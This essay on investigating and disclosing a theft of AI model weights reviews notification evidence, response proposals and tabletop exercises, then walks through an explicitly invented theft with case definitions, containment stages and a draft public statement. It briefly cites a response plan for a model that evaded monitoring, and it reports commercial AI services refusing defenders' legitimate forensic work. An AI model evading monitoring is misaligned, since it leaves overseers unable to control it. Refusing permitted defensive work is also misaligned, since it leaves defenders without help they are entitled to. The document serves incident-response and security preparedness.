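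Evidence about organisations is more encouraging. In 2014, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues emailed the operators of networks that still had Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014) reports that operators who got the email fixed the flaw at a rate 47% higher than a group not yet contacted. The researchers had confirmed by scanning that these networks were vulnerable, so the result supports specific warnings but doesn't show how organisations would respond to a notice that they might be affected.

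In Europe, organisations must notify the data protection authority of any breach likely to create a risk, but need to tell individuals only when the risk is high. The European Data Protection Board's breach guidelines say this higher threshold protects people from needless notices and the fatigue they cause. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of how many unnecessary notices it takes before people stop reading them.

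The evidence on late notice comes mostly from individual cases. OpenAI, for example, took 30 days after finding the Medicare access to tell Australia's government about it. An organisation can lose its logs because of a delay like this, but there is little evidence of how much harm an average week of delay causes.

A developer can still estimate whether to widen a warning. Suppose 1,000 organisations might be affected and 20 really are. The developer has specific evidence about 100 of them, including 15 of the affected ones. Assume that 60% of organisations check their systems after a specific notice, with dates and network addresses, and 30% do so after a general one:

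| Who gets a notice | Affected organisations that check | All organisations that check |
|---|---|---|
| General notice to all 1,000 | 6 | 300 |
| Specific notice to 100 | 9 | 60 |
| Specific notice to 100, general notice to the other 900 | 10.5 | 330 |

With these numbers, warning only the 100 gets more affected organisations to check than sending everyone the same vague notice. Also sending a general notice to the other 900 gets an average of 1.5 more affected organisations to check. If each check costs $2,000 and finding an affected organisation saves $100,000, as in the earlier example, the extra checks cost $540,000 and save $150,000.

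But if the general notice includes one network address that a recipient can search for in a few minutes, a check might cost only $200. The extra notices would cost $54,000 and save the same $150,000, so warning all 1,000 would be worthwhile. Making the check easier could therefore justify a wider warning, even if the developer learns nothing more about who was affected.

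## Proposed procedures, worked through on a hypothetical weight theft

Reporting laws specify when a developer must notify someone, but not how to work out who was affected. Several published proposals cover parts of that problem. None includes a test on a weight theft, and most address other kinds of incident.

### Existing proposals and exercises

Early plans focused on models that the developer still controlled. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) listed five kinds of restriction: blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing capabilities, prohibiting certain uses, and shutting the model down. It divided the work into preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. It covered only models whose developer controls access, because the restrictions are largely unenforceable on open-source models. They are no easier to enforce on a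 stolen copy.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (August 2026) defines white-box access as access to a model's internals, grey-box as access to a deployed model's logs and prompts, and black-box as access to its inputs and outputs alone. After a theft, the developer has white-box access to its own model but at best black-box access to the thief's copy.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* also ranks nine kinds of evidence by how quickly they disappear. The memory of AI chips comes first, because the next request may overwrite it. Logs of the model's requests and responses are fifth, and weights and training data come last. The list suits the paper's example, a financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. A team investigating a theft would need to add storage access logs and records held by outside companies. The paper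 describes its workflow as "a first scaffold, not a validated standard".

Another plan, posted online in August 2026 as an early draft for criticism, covers the first 72 hours. The developer spends the first six hours preserving evidence, before anyone settles on an explanation. An independent evaluator then checks the developer's account, experts assess the consequences, and officials decide whom to warn. By the third day, the public learns that an investigation is under way and when to expect an update. The plan was written for a case in which a model may have produced a new hacking technique and evaded monitoring, but separating diagnosis from decisions would be just as useful after a theft.

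*AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, ranks incident-response playbooks third among its most cost-effective priorities. It calls for practice exercises, partly to settle who has the authority to take disruptive steps, and recommends that companies test playbooks before adopting them widely. Some of its authors work for Irregular, which could gain business from several of the recommendations, though RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

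In one published exercise, Nexus SecOps' *SC-112*, six to eight players have three to four hours to deal with a senior engineer who steals a $45 million model. The players include lawyers and human resources staff as well as security specialists, which makes sense when the suspect is an employee. The exercise is teaching material about an invented company, so it provides no evidence that a particular procedure works.

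Government exercises have produced more findings, but those findings are about misuse. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the fictional scenario, criminals exploited a hosted model, then an open-weight rival appeared with similar abilities and few safeguards. Officials without agreed thresholds spent time debating whether they faced a crisis. Participants found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence.

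There are few known thefts to test a procedure on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though this finding seems to leave out smaller cases such as NovelAI's.

### An invented theft and its case definitions

All numbers in this example are invented. A developer discovers that three weeks ago an unfamiliar account read 900 GB of a 1 TB checkpoint. Over the next day, about 1 TB left the network for an address nobody recognises. Three hours of storage logs from the night of the read are missing, and they might have recorded the rest of it. The developer keeps network logs for 60 days, so the oldest ones date from 39 days before the transfer.

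If the costs are the same as in the earlier examples, the team should examine any machine with more than a 0.05% chance of being affected, and warn any organisation with more than a 2% chance.

The team writes separate definitions for three populations:

| Grade | Internal systems | Holders of a copy | Downstream victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A log or disk shows activity that no employee or scheduled job explains | Their equipment contains a file with the checkpoint's hash, or weights that match it | They suffered harm, and a holder's records show that the stolen model contributed to it |
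| Probable | The machine sent or received unexplained traffic, but no record shows why | They received a transfer of about the right size from the developer or another holder | A holder's records show use of the model against them, but nobody has confirmed harm |
| Possible | An intruder on a confirmed machine could have reached it, and its logs are missing | They run a service whose answers resemble the model's | A holder's notes name them as a target |

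The internal definitions aren't tied to a particular login, so the team can still discover a second way in. The victim definitions all depend on records from a holder. Most people harmed with a stolen model would not meet even the loosest one, so the team could infer little from an empty column about how many victims there are.

### The first six hours

The team stops automatic deletion of logs across the whole company, because it would lose the oldest day of network records for each day it waited. It then copies the memory of the 40 machines that connected to the checkpoint's storage that night. It does this before copying their disks because a restart would erase the memory. The company is preserving records of thousands of machines, but nobody has to read most of them yet.

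The suspicious read and transfer justify examining the 40 machines and the unfamiliar account. The team privately asks its cloud provider to save the provider's records. The team warns nobody else, because a contractor may have made a backup. If someone produces a backup whose hash matches the checkpoint's, the zone shrinks to the account and anyone who read the backup. If nobody can, or if the account appears on other machines, the zone grows.

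### Days one to three

No contractor made a backup, and the company's backup provider has no file of that size. Two of the 40 machines show commands that nobody can explain. The unfamiliar account was created with an administrator's login while the administrator was on a flight with no internet access. A theft now looks likely, so the team also examines the 250 other machines that someone with that login could control.

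The destination address belongs to a server that somebody rented from a hosting company. The team treats it as a probable holder of the weights and asks the company to save the server's disk without telling the customer. The team also informs a government agency and gives four other developers the address so they can search for it. If the developer has signed the EU Code, it reports the breach within the five-day deadline. A public warning at this point would alert the thief without giving people anything useful to do. But if somebody has posted the weights for download, the developer should warn the public immediately.

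AI tools could speed up the search if they will process material from an attack. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) reports that Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct its July break-in in hours instead of days. The commercial services Hugging Face first tried blocked the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it used a Chinese open-weight model. Ondrejka's company sells AI software to the military and has an interest in looser access rules. Even so, a developer should check before an incident that its investigators have a model that will do this work, on machines the intruder can't reach.

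### Day eight: a finding that widens the zone

The cloud provider has kept a year of network records. They show the same address exchanging data with a second group of 1,200 machines 130 days before the transfer, long before the developer's network logs begin. The team moves back the start date in its case definition and adds all 1,200 machines to the zone, along with an older checkpoint stored there.

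One of the 250 machines added earlier (0.4%) turned out to be compromised. At that rate, about five of the 1,200 would also be compromised, and each has eight times the probability needed to justify examining it. The new evidence doesn't point to any more outside organisations, but the team asks the four other developers to search back to the earlier date.

### Week three: a finding that narrows it

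The second group of machines sends its access logs to a separate system that the intruder could not edit, and those logs are complete. Outside investigators test the team's search by planting 200 artificial traces of an intruder in a copy of the logs. The team finds 190 of them.

On the real logs, the search flags 20 machines, four of which prove to be compromised. For each of the other 1,180, the chance of being compromised falls from 0.4% to about 0.02%, below the threshold for examining it by hand. If the search had found only half the planted traces, the chance would still be 0.2%, and the team would have to keep investigating. The team also finds only routine reads of the older checkpoint in the logs, so it removes that checkpoint from the zone.

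That calculation treats each machine separately, but an intruder might return through any compromised machine the team has missed. The chance that at least one of the 1,180 is compromised is still about 21%. Examining them all at $50 each would cost $59,000, which would be worth paying to prevent a $5 million loss. The team instead saves their disks and rebuilds every machine from a clean copy, which costs less and prevents an intruder from returning through them. It can then stop examining the 1,180.

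The rented server's disk contains a file whose hash matches the checkpoint's, so the server goes on the list of holders as confirmed. Its connection records show that a computer at another address downloaded about 1 TB two days after the theft. That computer goes on the list as a probable holder, but the police can't identify its owner.

The disk also contains notes naming 14 companies and the software they use. Nothing shows that anyone used the model against them, so they are possible victims. The team estimates that each has at least a 5% chance of being affected, which is above the 2% threshold, so it sends them private notices with dates and addresses to search for.

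### Week four: an interim statement

By week four, the developer has less reason to keep the theft secret. The thief has already moved the copy, the stolen login no longer works, and the 14 companies have had time to check their systems. A public statement can also reach people the developer has no way to identify. The tiers have changed as follows:

| Stage | Preserve | Examine | Warn privately | Warn publicly |
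|---|---|---|---|---|
| First six hours | All company logs, plus memory and disks from 40 machines | 40 machines | Cloud provider | Nobody |
| Days one to three | Also the rented server's disk | 290 machines | Also the hosting company, government and four developers | Nobody |
| Day eight | Also the cloud provider's older records | 1,490 machines | The same organisations, with an earlier start date | Nobody |
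| Week three | Also disks from the second group | 310 machines | Also the 14 named companies | Nobody |
| Week four | Everything saved so far | New leads only | Anyone a new lead identifies | Everyone |

An honest statement could read:

> On 3 March, somebody copied the weights of one of our models to a rented server. A second computer later downloaded a similar amount of data from that server. We do not know who controls that computer, who else has a copy, or whether anyone has used the model. We searched records from 1,490 of our machines and found that an intruder had used seven. We have not searched employees' personal devices. Three hours of storage records from the night of the theft are missing, and we have no network records from more than a year ago. In a test on part of our records, our search found 190 of 200 planted traces. The search may still have missed real traces, especially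 if the intruder did something we did not think to imitate. We have privately warned 14 companies the intruder may have planned to target. You could be affected even if you have not heard from us. We will publish an update on 5 May.

The developer should add practical advice based on what the model does well.

### When to stop

The team can stop searching its own machines once it has dealt with every confirmed and probable case, a full search for the latest indicators finds nothing new, and examining the remaining machines, singly or as a group, would likely prevent too little harm to be worthwhile.

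The search for holders can't end the same way, because a copy may sit unused for years. When the team runs out of leads, it should record the question as unresolved, scan public services for the model's fingerprint every few months, and keep a way for outsiders to report harm. It should resume the investigation if a scan finds a match, a missing log turns up, or somebody demands a ransom.

### Objections to the procedure

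The hypothetical developer was lucky to have so much evidence. Its cloud provider had kept a year of records, the second group's logs were complete, and the thief left a readable disk on a rented server. Real developers may have none of these. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that participants in its discussions were concerned that many AI labs still have security closer to that of a start-up or a university, which leaves them vulnerable to undetected intrusions.

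Without the cloud provider's records, the team would have stopped at 290 machines and missed the four compromised ones in the second group. A machine with missing logs still counts as a possible case under the case definition if the intruder could have reached it. The developer can rebuild such a machine without knowing whether anyone broke in, but it still won't know what, if anything, the intruder took, so it should assume that the intruder copied everything the machine could read.

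Investigating may also alert the thief. An intruder who still has access might notice that machines have gone offline, then read the team's messages or delete evidence. The team should communicate outside the company's network, save evidence before changing anything, and close all the intruder's known routes at once. In this case the thief has had the weights for three weeks, so it is too late for secrecy to prevent the theft, though it can still protect evidence.

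Secrecy also delays warnings. If the avoidable loss halves every week, as in the earlier example, then after a three-day wait an affected company can no longer prevent about a quarter of that loss. A delay of a day or two seems reasonable while a hosting company saves a disk, but waiting weeks in the hope that the thief will reveal something would be much harder to justify.

The developer controls most of the evidence and would benefit if the transfer turned out to be a harmless backup. Shamir and colleagues report that officials in the European exercises had to rely on whatever information the fictional developer chose to share. Outside investigators can help if they receive the original logs and can choose what to search. They can also test the developer's search with planted traces, as in week three. Their contract should let them publish a list of what they could not examine.

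Government investigators could contribute information that a private firm can't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that governments have access to classified threat intelligence that AI developers lack. An intelligence agency might recognise the rented server from an earlier operation and know whom its users usually target.

If one of the four other developers finds the server's address in its logs, it may have evidence about the thief that the first developer lacks. *AI Security Priorities* suggests a permanent organisation for sharing such evidence, like those in finance and energy, and favours sharing it quickly even if it is incomplete. It also identifies obstacles, including competition law and companies' fear of liability.

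*Thoughts*, Lucas's commentary on a CISA exercise about AI incidents, argues that "information sharing" is too broad a problem and that people should ask what information each party lacks. In the hypothetical theft, the other developers need only a network address, a range of dates and someone to contact. The developer whose weights were stolen can provide these without revealing anything about its model. But it won't send them if it mistakes the transfer for a backup, so an outside investigator should review the evidence before the developer closes the case.
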